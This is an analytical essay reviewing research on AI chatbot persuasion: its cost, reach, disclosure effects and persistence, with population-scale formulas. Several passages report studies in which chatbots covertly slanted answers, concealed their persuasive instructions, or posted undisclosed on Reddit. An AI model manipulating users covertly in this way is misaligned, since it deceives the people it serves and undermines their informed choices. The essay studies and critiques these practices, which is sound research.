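The first premise is true of almost all the trials, though participants were only partly captive. In the institute's largest persuasion study, participants were paid only to start the conversation, and most continued without extra pay. A campaign might therefore keep many voters talking if it could get them to start. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention or to change a view they already hold.

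Political scientists have long treated persuasion as two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses both steps to compare the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. Simon reports its estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot's replies cost very little to produce, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably spent on reaching people. By these estimates, AI lowers the cost per persuaded voter by a quarter to a half, far less than it lowers the cost of writing the arguments.

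The weak response to campaign chatbots is some evidence for the second premise. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Voters ignore texts from human campaigners too, so the low rate may have little to do with AI, but the argument depends only on the rate being low. The AI Security Institute also notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its most effective conversations were long and full of information, and that it is unclear to what extent people would have such conversations voluntarily.

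An experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the third premise. Some participants talked with a model instructed to argue for one political side, some had an ordinary informational conversation with a model, and some had no conversation. The models instructed to argue persuaded people. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had declared in advance to be of interest. Participants in the ordinary conversations were as captive as the others, so the effects seen in the trials depend on someone telling the model to argue as well as on people's attention.

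### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the argument in a preregistered field experiment. Kalla had also worked on the benchmark that ranked Claude as the most persuasive model, which is part of the research that the argument criticises. The researchers built their own chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

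| Group | Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | A chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| Overt | An unmodified chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |
| Comparison | An unmodified chatbot | – | – |

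The overt group makes the small result for the stealth group much more convincing. Similar people readily changed their views on the same policy when a chatbot argued with them openly, so unusual stubbornness or fixed opinions about the policy are unlikely to explain the small result. The overt group moved 21 points, close to the 12 to 19 that the benchmark found for four models in assigned conversations about other policies. The field experiment therefore reproduced the usual survey result, but the effect shrank to almost nothing when the chatbot had to wait for an opportunity to persuade.

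Measured in standard deviations, the overt conversation had about 11 times the effect of eight weeks of stealth. Measured in percentage points, the ratio is 21, but the stealth effect was rounded to 1 point and could be between 0.5 and 1.5, so the ratio could be between 14 and 42.

The sample size shows roughly which effects the experiment could rule out. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and a 95% interval would extend 0.085 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, or from about −0.05 to 0.12 for the stealth chatbot. If 30% of the participants had left before the end, that interval would run from −0.07 to 0.14. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow both intervals. So the true effect of the stealth chatbot may have been zero, or three or four times the estimate, but it was almost certainly less than half the effect of the overt conversation.

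Dropout could also distort the comparison, for example if the people who disagreed most with the slanted chatbot quit because of it. A modest imbalance could create or hide an effect of 0.034, but would hardly explain a gap of 0.33 between the two treatments.

What the result implies for other subjects depends on how often the policy came up. The experiment estimates the effect of being given the slanted chatbot, which combines two quantities:

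average effect = share of users who met the argument × average effect on those users

The average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that every user encountered the argument and moved by that amount, or that one in ten encountered it and moved by 0.34, almost as much as in the overt conversation. In the first case covert slanting hardly works, and in the second it works well on the few people it reaches. Only the average matters for public opinion on this one policy over these eight weeks. But for a subject that people raise with their chatbots every day, we would expect another tiny effect in the first case and a large one in the second.

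### Subjects on which people ask for advice

Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. The experiment is good evidence for this conclusion when an economic policy comes up in passing, but there are several reasons not to extend the conclusion to everything people discuss with AI.

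People start conversations with AI themselves when they want advice about their health or careers, and politics can come up in the same way. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information, and that chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. A person who asks which candidate to vote for hasn't chosen a persuasive conversation but may get one anyway, so in such cases the second premise of the captive-attention argument is true but irrelevant.

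The stealth chatbot also slanted its answers in only one way, by arguing against what the user already thought. An assistant could instead leave out inconvenient facts or strengthen views the user already holds. David Rand, a senior author of two large studies of AI persuasion, warned in comments reported by AIhub that even arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by omission. It is uncertain whether such methods would work better. A chatbot has the most room to change people's views when it argues with opponents, and in the institute's largest study the effect on opponents was well above the average. Someone without an opinion might be even easier to influence, or might not care enough to keep reading.

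The modified chatbot addressed the subject only when it came up. A company that wanted to influence its users could have its chatbot raise the subject, which would increase exposure but also make the slant easier to notice. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using the same assistant, although longer use helps the persuader only if the small effects last.

These replies identify what the experiment did not test, but they are not evidence that the effect is large on another subject or with another kind of slant. Showing that would require a trial of the same quality.

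### Real elections, assigned conversations

Trials run during real election campaigns can still rely on assigned conversations. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues describe experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,000 people took part in the United States, about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

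In about six minutes, the AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, and the largest came from a smaller experiment with 500 people on a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts.

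Testing persuasion on elections made the opinions more realistic. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had spent years forming a view of Donald Trump and were hearing about both candidates every day. The effect of 3.9 points is well below the 9.4 that the institute found for policies. This fits Simon's remark that established views are hard to shift, since far fewer people can have had a settled view on psychedelics. Scientific American also reports that the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade.

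Although an election was under way, exposure was no more natural than in any other trial. The researchers chose who talked with the AI and which candidate it supported. The results therefore show what happens to voters who have the conversation, but not how many would start one. Nature Asia (2025) similarly cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political environments.

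The comparison with advertising has the same gap. A television advertisement reaches viewers who never asked for it. If it has a quarter of the chatbot's effect on each person, it has the larger total effect once it reaches more than four times as many people.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The chatbots in most persuasion trials had instructions to hide their aim. In ordinary life, people often know or guess why a campaign is contacting them, and a law could require campaigns to tell them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much this knowledge matters. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults from Prolific talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, in what the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive in the institute's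 largest study, and used that study's "information" prompt. Everyone got the same chatbot, and only the notice beside it differed.

| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label saying that AI had generated the content | 13.1 |
| The same label, with the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98–99% said so afterwards, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. This suggests that labels may add little under the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to make sure users know when they are dealing with an AI.

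The instructions revealed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would do so, and that it was supposed to conceal its goal. They reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, with an interval from 4.4 to 9.3. Participants who read them also argued back more in their minds and found the campaign's methods less acceptable.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe this as cutting persuasion roughly in half. The reduction in points is more certain than the fraction, because 12.6 and 6.3 are changes from the first rating to the second, and no group had a neutral conversation for comparison. If 2 points of each change would have appeared after any chat, for example, the notice removed about 60% of the persuasion.

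Other researchers have found that warnings have smaller effects. The advance warning in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments reduced the AI's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. The warning about political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested also left most of the effect intact. The notice in the British experiment may have reduced the AI's effect more because it revealed an instruction to conceal the goal. The researchers tested all parts of the notice together, so they cannot say which part was responsible.

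Disclosure might further reduce a campaign's influence by discouraging people from starting the conversation. This experiment could not measure that, because everyone had to complete two rounds before moving on. Outside a paid study, some people who read the instructions would have closed the window. Here, participants who had read them wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0), perhaps because they had more to object to.

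In the eight-week experiment, the stealth chatbot had an advantage over the open one if knowing about an attempt to persuade makes people resist it. Its effect was still less than a tenth as large, so concealment fell far short of making up for the lack of a concentrated argument that held someone's attention for ten minutes.

### Would anyone have noticed?

Tadepalli calls the studies "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for signs of AI persuasion outside them. If AI were as influential in the world as it is in trials, Tadepalli argues, it should be visible by now, and it isn't. The essay offers four main pieces of evidence:

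- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost heavily.
- Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, although successful AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans.
- In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.
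- The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

Missing evidence counts against an effect only if the effect would probably have left evidence. The advertisements are a poor test because viewers could only watch them, while the trials that worry people studied conversation. Nor does anyone know whether the Republicans would have lost by more without the advertisements.

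Campaign chatbots are closer to what the trials measured, but their effect would not show up in an election result. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% of them reply, and one in ten of those who reply changes their vote. That is 1,700 votes, or 0.17% of the people contacted. Polls can miss by four points, so they could not detect a change this small.

The influence operations failed at an earlier step. Tadepalli notes that many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Their lack of an audience supports the premise that attention is scarce, but it provides very little evidence about how the same messages would affect people who read them. OpenAI could also report only the operations it had caught. A reader who changed their mind after seeing several fake accounts would not know the accounts were fake, and so could not tell anyone about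 it.

This evidence can't distinguish a small effect from none, so it doesn't support Tadepalli's answer of "no" to whether persuasion in studies carries over to the real world. It does count against the most dramatic forecasts, in which whoever uses the most AI wins by a wide margin, because a swing of ten points would have been hard to miss. Simon makes the more modest claim that AI persuasion is real but will make less difference than some people say, because the bottlenecks will remain for the foreseeable future.

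### The experiment on Reddit

A more direct test is to have an AI argue with people who don't know they are in an experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them.

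*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) recounts what followed. The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The platform banned the accounts, the preprint was no longer publicly available, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The researchers had finished collecting data before the moderators heard of the experiment, although the case is usually known as a discontinued experiment.

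Persuasion studies often withhold information from participants, as the institute's largest study did until the debrief, but those participants had agreed to take part in research. The Reddit users had not, and they could not withdraw from a study they didn't know existed. This limits what researchers can learn about exposure, because people must be told about a study to consent to it, and an encounter they have been told about is no longer fully natural.

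The eight-week experiment falls between assigned conversations and ordinary use. Participants joined a study and used a chatbot the researchers had built, so their situation was not quite ordinary. But they chose what to talk about, which participants in a one-off persuasion trial cannot do.

The Reddit experiment would have had a narrow result even if its methods had been acceptable. People go to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their opinions, whereas most people who open a chatbot to plan a holiday aren't seeking a debate. The preprint was also withdrawn, so there is no published estimate of how far the experiment's comments changed anyone's mind.

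## Scale: from an average effect to a population

To estimate how far AI conversations move a whole population, we have to combine the result of a trial with the number of people who have such conversations. The simplest formula is:

average shift in the population = *p* × (*e* − *a*) × *r*

Here *p* is the share of people exposed to the kind of conversation the trial tested, which comes from surveys and records of chatbot use. The average effect on an exposed person is *e*, which comes from trials. The effect of what those people would otherwise have encountered is *a*, which is zero if that was nothing on the subject. A trial that compares AI with a human persuader or a search engine estimates *e* − *a* directly, provided AI replaces that alternative in practice. Persistence is *r*, which comes from follow-up surveys. The formula assumes that both effects fade at the same rate.

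Suppose that 13% of voters each have one conversation with an AI that moves them 10 points in the same direction, and that they would otherwise have heard nothing. Average opinion immediately shifts by 0.13 × 10 = 1.3 points. If 40% of the effect remains a month later, the shift is then about 0.5 points. If each conversation instead replaced one with a human canvasser who would have moved the voter 6 points, the AI adds only 4 points per voter, and the immediate shift is 0.13 × 4, or about 0.5 points.

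The direction of the conversations matters even more. If half of them push one way and half the other, the average shift is zero. With a 60–40 split, it is 0.13 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), or 0.26 points.

### One British voter in eight

The 13% comes from an AI Security Institute study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of 4 July 2024. Among people who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs, which is equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters.

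The paper's abstract describes these people as seeking information relevant to their electoral choice in the week before the election. The survey question was broader, covering the previous four weeks and any "UK current affairs or political issues", so somebody who asked about a rail strike in mid-June would count. When the same survey asked which sources people had used to find out about politics and current affairs, only 9% chose chatbots, while 54% chose television and 27% newspapers. Using 9% in the formula reduces the shift from 1.3 points to 0.9.

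A bigger problem with the example is that these people were asking for information, and nobody had instructed the chatbot to persuade them. The 10-point effect comes from conversations in which the chatbot was set up to persuade, so multiplying it by 13% gives the shift that would follow if someone secretly instructed all of these chatbots to campaign for the same side. None of the surveys described here measured how many people have talked with a chatbot set up to persuade them.

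Luettgau and colleagues also ran trials that measured an effect more suitable for estimates about people seeking information. In the first, 1,147 people from Prolific researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a chatbot or a search engine. They rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, before and after the research. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took slightly less time, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

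In the formula, *e* is positive here but *a* is about as large, so the net shift is close to zero however many people use chatbots. Researching the four subjects also moved participants' opinions on them towards progressive views, about equally with chatbots and with search. Without the search group, the trial would have seemed to show that chatbots move voters to the left.

The evidence that chatbots and search are equal is less precise than it sounds. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, research improved knowledge by an average of 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are therefore consistent with an advantage for search of about a third of the average gain, or an advantage for chatbots of about half of it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible,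 and they take their interval as support for equality because it contains this whole range. But an interval shows practical equality only when it fits inside the negligible range. This one extends past both ends, so it leaves open whether the two tools are practically equal.

In further trials, 1,711 people used GPT-4o, which had either no special instructions or instructions to be persuasive or sycophantic. The instructions made no detectable difference to what people believed, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that people learned as much even from chatbots told to persuade. This is reassuring about average knowledge, but it is not evidence that the persuasion failed, because the persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random. If it had moved half of its users strongly one way and half strongly the other, the average would have stayed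 the same, and the published comparison does not separate the two sides.

The survey gives some idea of how far real influences cancel out. Among people who had used chatbots for political information, 47% said the chatbots had influenced their perspective. Of those, 63% reported a liberal influence and 37% a conservative one. The net share of voters who reported moving in a liberal direction is 0.13 × 0.47 × (0.63 − 0.37), or 1.6%. However, people may misjudge what influenced them, and the survey had no comparison group to show what they would have thought without a chatbot.

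The institute concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". This is a fair reading for the chatbots and search engines of the time, but Luettgau and colleagues did not test any model known for a strong political bias. They also note that most search engines now offer AI-generated summaries. Someone who searches instead of asking a chatbot may therefore still read an AI's answer, which makes the alternative in the formula harder to define.

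### How many people ask about politics

The newest figures come from the United States. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, just before the midterm elections. Two polls from the spring used different questions about politics. One surveyed 1,000 adults (Verasight, 2026, *Views on AI in elections*), and the other surveyed 1,892 registered voters (described in caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults about their use of chatbots in general.

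| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, July 2024 | UK eligible voters | asking a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the past four weeks | 13% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | US adults | anything other than "never" using chatbots to learn about politics | about 44% |
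| caucusai, May 2026 | US registered voters | planning to get political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Van Green, October 2026 | US adults | using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, and much of that gap must come from the questions. Asking about one election excludes people who use a chatbot to follow a trade dispute, and planning a search in May is different from doing one in October. The table shows that the choice of survey question can change the formula's result as much as the choice of AI model can. It does not show that political use fell from 13% to 8%.

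Even the 8% includes many people who only wanted to check a fact. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the October survey, 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard or read. Only 40%, or 3.2% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. This is probably the group whose votes a biased chatbot could most easily change. If it moved all of them by 10 points in the same direction, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.3 points.

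These surveys may also miss exposure that people do not choose. The caucusai article predicts that far more voters will encounter AI-generated election information in search results than in chatbots. But a summary above a list of links is a much weaker treatment than a ten-minute argument, and the conversation trials do not measure the effect of such summaries.

Records of conversations show what people do when they bring up politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used AI models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included asking how a government benefit works. In the largest collection, elections and voting were the subject of only 4.8% of the political conversations, or about one in 600 of all conversations. Across the three collections,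 people used their political messages as follows:

| Purpose | Share of political messages |
|---|---|
| Getting information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Writing or drafting | 13.0% |
| Summarising, translating or otherwise processing a document | 11.8% |
| Expressing an opinion or arguing | 9.4% |

The 3.9% is compatible with the higher survey figures because it is a share of conversations, not of people. Someone who has 50 conversations a month and mentions politics in two of them counts as exposed in a survey, but only 4% of their conversations are political.

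Zu's results support the view that political conversations with AI are mostly requests for help. They also suggest that some people have long political conversations with AI without being paid. In the largest collection, politics appeared in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and in 12.4% of those with 11 or more. But none of the collections is a sample of the public. Politics was most common, at 18.7%, in the collection of conversations that users had chosen to share.

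Exposure also changes with events. When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the political share of American conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points, and the share of political conversations in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points. A value of *p* measured in a quiet month would be too low for election week.

### How many people seek company

Before their month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about their use of AI. In the previous year, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

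The trial's effects should not be applied to most of the people in that third. Participants talked with the chatbot every weekday, so the closest match is the 4% who seek company from AI daily. In the trial, people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship differed by 5.8 points between warm and cold chatbots. Multiplying that difference by 33% gives a population shift of 1.9 points, while multiplying it by 4% gives 0.2. The smaller figure is more reasonable, especially since a single conversation had no lasting effect.

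Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for the Oxford Internet Institute. The AI Security Institute was one of the funders. Among the 68% of respondents who used language models at least weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, 25% for deep conversations and 14% for role-play. About 21% of all respondents were therefore weekly users who sought such support. The survey's press release is titled *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), but a single survey cannot show an increase.

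The 33% and 21% figures are probably both too high for the country as a whole. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the census, but the participants had signed up for a study of conversations with AI. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, and 93% of their respondents had used a language model at least once. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which only 58% had ever used one and 35% did so weekly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2025/26 survey found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. If 31% of the weekly users in the Ipsos study seek support from a language model, they make up 11% of British adults. In the United States, Pew's February survey found that one adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support.

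Many of the trials also recruit from Prolific, so samples like these can distort both the exposure and effect terms of the formula. If Prolific members were twice as likely as other people to use AI and twice as easy to persuade, multiplying exposure by effect would overstate the shift in the population fourfold.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

An early attempt to include reach came in May 2025, when Chen and colleagues published their framework for comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person:

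cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ effect per person reached

The effect came from a trial in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. Support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 5 points higher about a month later. The researchers used the 5-point effect on policy support, so a "persuaded voter" in their estimate is one extra supporter of a policy, not an extra vote.

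To find the cost of reaching people, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on the advertisements and got 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. At 5 extra supporters per 100 conversations, each extra supporter cost $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered that to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

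In the trial, a video of a teacher arguing for the policy worked about as well as the chatbot. The $100 figure for traditional campaigning assumes that such a video would cost 5 cents per view as a YouTube advertisement and keep only 1% of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per supporter, and at just over 2% it would cost the same as the cheapest chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated it. Their estimate therefore does not establish that chatbots were the cheaper way to persuade people, even in 2025.

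Chen and colleagues' evidence on reach depends less on such assumptions. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. They calculate that showing it to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra supporters, an average shift of 0.04 percentage points among everyone who saw it.

This estimate uses an outdated effect. The two models in the 2025 trials did no better than videos, but the later benchmark that ranked Claude first found that newer chatbots did clearly better. The low response rate seems more likely to last, since campaign texts in Wisconsin led to conversations at almost the same rate.

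### What multiplication leaves out

The formula treats people as if they never talked to each other. Suppose that each point of change in one person causes a total of *s* points of change among the people they talk to, who then influence others in the same way. The full shift is:

direct shift × (1 + *s* + *s*² + …) = direct shift ÷ (1 − *s*)

This holds when *s* is between −1 and 1. If *s* is 0.2, the 1.3 points in the first example grow to 1.6. If friends react against the new opinion and *s* is −0.2, the 1.3 points shrink to 1.1.

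The persuasion trials cannot estimate *s*, because participants took part alone and the researchers did not question their friends. Smaller experiments suggest that *s* is not zero. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants joined a persuasive dialogue alongside a second AI agent. Their attitudes changed more when this agent accepted the arguments midway. When it held out until the end, their attitudes to eating habits changed less than in the control condition. People might react differently to a friend who changes their mind, but the result fits older research on conformity.

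A conversation with AI can also change how people treat each other afterwards. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people whose chatbot had opposed their views later paid more attention to the quality of another person's reasoning, while those whose chatbot had reinforced their views paid more attention to friendliness and warmth. Measuring only how much people agree with a policy would not detect this influence.

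It also matters who is exposed. Zu mentions the "two-step flow", a classic theory in which opinion leaders pass on what they learn from the media to everyone else. Exposing 13% of voters could have a larger effect than the formula predicts if the people who ask chatbots about politics are the ones whose relatives ask them how to vote. If they mostly keep politics to themselves, it could have little effect beyond them.

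A party that is losing ground to a rival's persuasive chatbot can also pay for its own, which brings the average shift closer to zero. Chen and colleagues note that competition for attention also tends to raise advertising prices before a major election. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could limit itself if people learned to dismiss arguments they recognised as coming from AI, though the researchers consider the evidence for this weak so far.

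The average shift in opinion can be zero even when many people change their views. If 6.5% of voters move 10 points left and another 6.5% move 10 points right, the average stays the same, but 13% of voters have moved. If the first group was already on the left and the second on the right, they are now 20 points further apart. The political-knowledge trials could have missed this, because Luettgau and colleagues measured changes in extremism by counting people who crossed the midpoint of the scale. A person who went from mild to strong agreement would not be counted.

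Averages can hide serious harm for a similar reason. Suppose that one adult in 1,000 becomes dependent on a chatbot and loses 50 points on a 100-point scale of wellbeing. The average falls by only 0.05 points, too little for an ordinary survey to detect, yet in a country with 50 million adults, 50,000 people would be harmed this badly. A trial with 2,000 participants would include about two of them. Such cases are unlikely to be spread evenly. Kirk and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to have used AI for company or support, and that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as other people to have done so. A separate estimate for heavy users, based on their own exposure and effect, would measure this danger better than an average over all adults.

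## Persistence: whether small effects add up

The estimates of scale counted one conversation per person. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for years will have thousands, so even a tiny effect could matter if it is cumulative, meaning that several conversations leave a larger change than one does. Whether effects accumulate depends on how long a single effect lasts and on what a second conversation does to someone already affected by the first.

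Effects could add up if a chatbot repeatedly pushes the same opinion. For example, it might argue for a carbon tax in January and again in February, and the user might end up slightly more in favour each time.

Small effects could also accumulate because people use AI for more things. Someone who gets useful advice about a rash may later ask about a job, and then about a marriage. AI's total influence can then grow even if no answer is more influential than the last, because more decisions involve AI. The chatbots may also change. Kirk and colleagues had an AI score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Someone whose habits stayed the same would therefore probably have used a more relationship-seeking chatbot each year.

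People pass changes on to friends and children. Suppose people keep 40% of a shift in opinion each month, and each point of that shift also produces 0.3 new points a month among the people around them. The total then falls by 30% a month instead of 60%. If each point produced 0.6 new points, the total would not fall, even though each person's own shift would keep fading. Habits can also pass between generations. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, younger adults were more likely to have sought company from AI, but we can't tell from a single survey whether they will keep doing so as they age.

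Nearly all the evidence on persistence concerns opinions, and most of it comes from following people up after a single push.

### One month after a conversation

In the first experiment of their 2024–25 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again a month later. The table gives GPT-4o's persuasive effects in points.

| Treatment | Immediately | One month later (95% interval) | Share remaining |
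|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten policies | 8.8 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| Conversation, wider set of policies | 9.0 | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| 200-word message, the same ten policies | 6.1 | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

More than half of the effect of a conversation disappeared within a month, but the rest was clearly above zero. The written message had a smaller effect at first, but that effect shrank less. In a direct comparison, the conversation's lead over the message fell from 2.9 points to about 0.1, although the data are compatible with a remaining lead of nearly two points. Much of conversation's persuasive advantage over text may therefore have been temporary, and a campaign focused on a vote a month away might do almost as well by sending a few paragraphs.

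These figures cover only people who gave ratings both times. Participants also read a debrief about AI persuasion, which ordinary chatbot users don't get. The debrief may have shortened the effects by leading some people to reconsider. But participants had also stated their new opinion on a scale right after the conversation. This may have prolonged the effects if some remembered their answer and wanted to be consistent with it.

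Shorter follow-ups in other areas have also found lasting changes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgements that were still present after 14 to 16 days. The study was small, with a planned minimum of 35 participants, and the paper calls for research on whether such effects fade or grow over months or years.

### Up to ten months after a conversation

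The longest follow-up comes from the trials that compared AI with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated their policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

| | Immediate effect, in points | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
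| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead over humans | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

AI's effect was still detectable and the human persuaders' effect was not, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that people forget what a human tells them sooner than what an AI tells them. AI could have kept from 3% to 26% of its immediate effect, and the human persuaders from 0% to 26% of theirs. These results are compatible with the assumption in the formula for scale that an AI's effect and the effect it replaces fade at the same rate.

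The researchers found no sign that AI's effect faded faster, though they had some reason to expect it. AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to examine the arguments and think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last as long. They also argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that vanished, some of which may never have been a change of mind.

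About 69% of the 4,055 people in those experiments returned. Their immediate response to AI had been about the same as the full sample's, so they had not been unusually easy to persuade. The return rate was similar whether people had talked with an AI or a human. Different kinds of people could still have returned from each group, but AI's lead over humans held up when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the sample and calculated bounds for this kind of loss. The 1.9-point estimate is less secure than the lead because it depends on a comparison with the control group and its interval comes close to zero. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, though they reused the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments.

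In the donation follow-up, about four and a half months later, participants got a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the difference between them had fallen from 14.7% of the bonus to 1.4%, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. This doesn't show that effects on actions fade faster than effects on opinions, because if the AI's lead in donations had shrunk to 14% of its original size, it would have been about 2 points, well inside that interval. It is unlikely, though, that more than about a third of the lead survived.

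### Adding up monthly conversations

Suppose a chatbot argues for the same policy once a month and each conversation moves a person 10 points. The total effect after a year depends on how the effects fade and combine, and two simple models give very different answers.

In the constant-fading model, 40% of whatever effect is present survives each month, roughly as in the one-month follow-up, and each new conversation adds 10 points to the remainder. Just after the second conversation the total is 10 + 4 = 14 points, and after the third it is 10 + 5.6 = 15.6. The increases keep shrinking, and the total approaches:

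10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

A month later, just before the next conversation, 40% of that effect is left, or 6.7 points. The person alternates between these two levels for as long as the conversations continue. If the conversations stop, the effect is almost gone within half a year.

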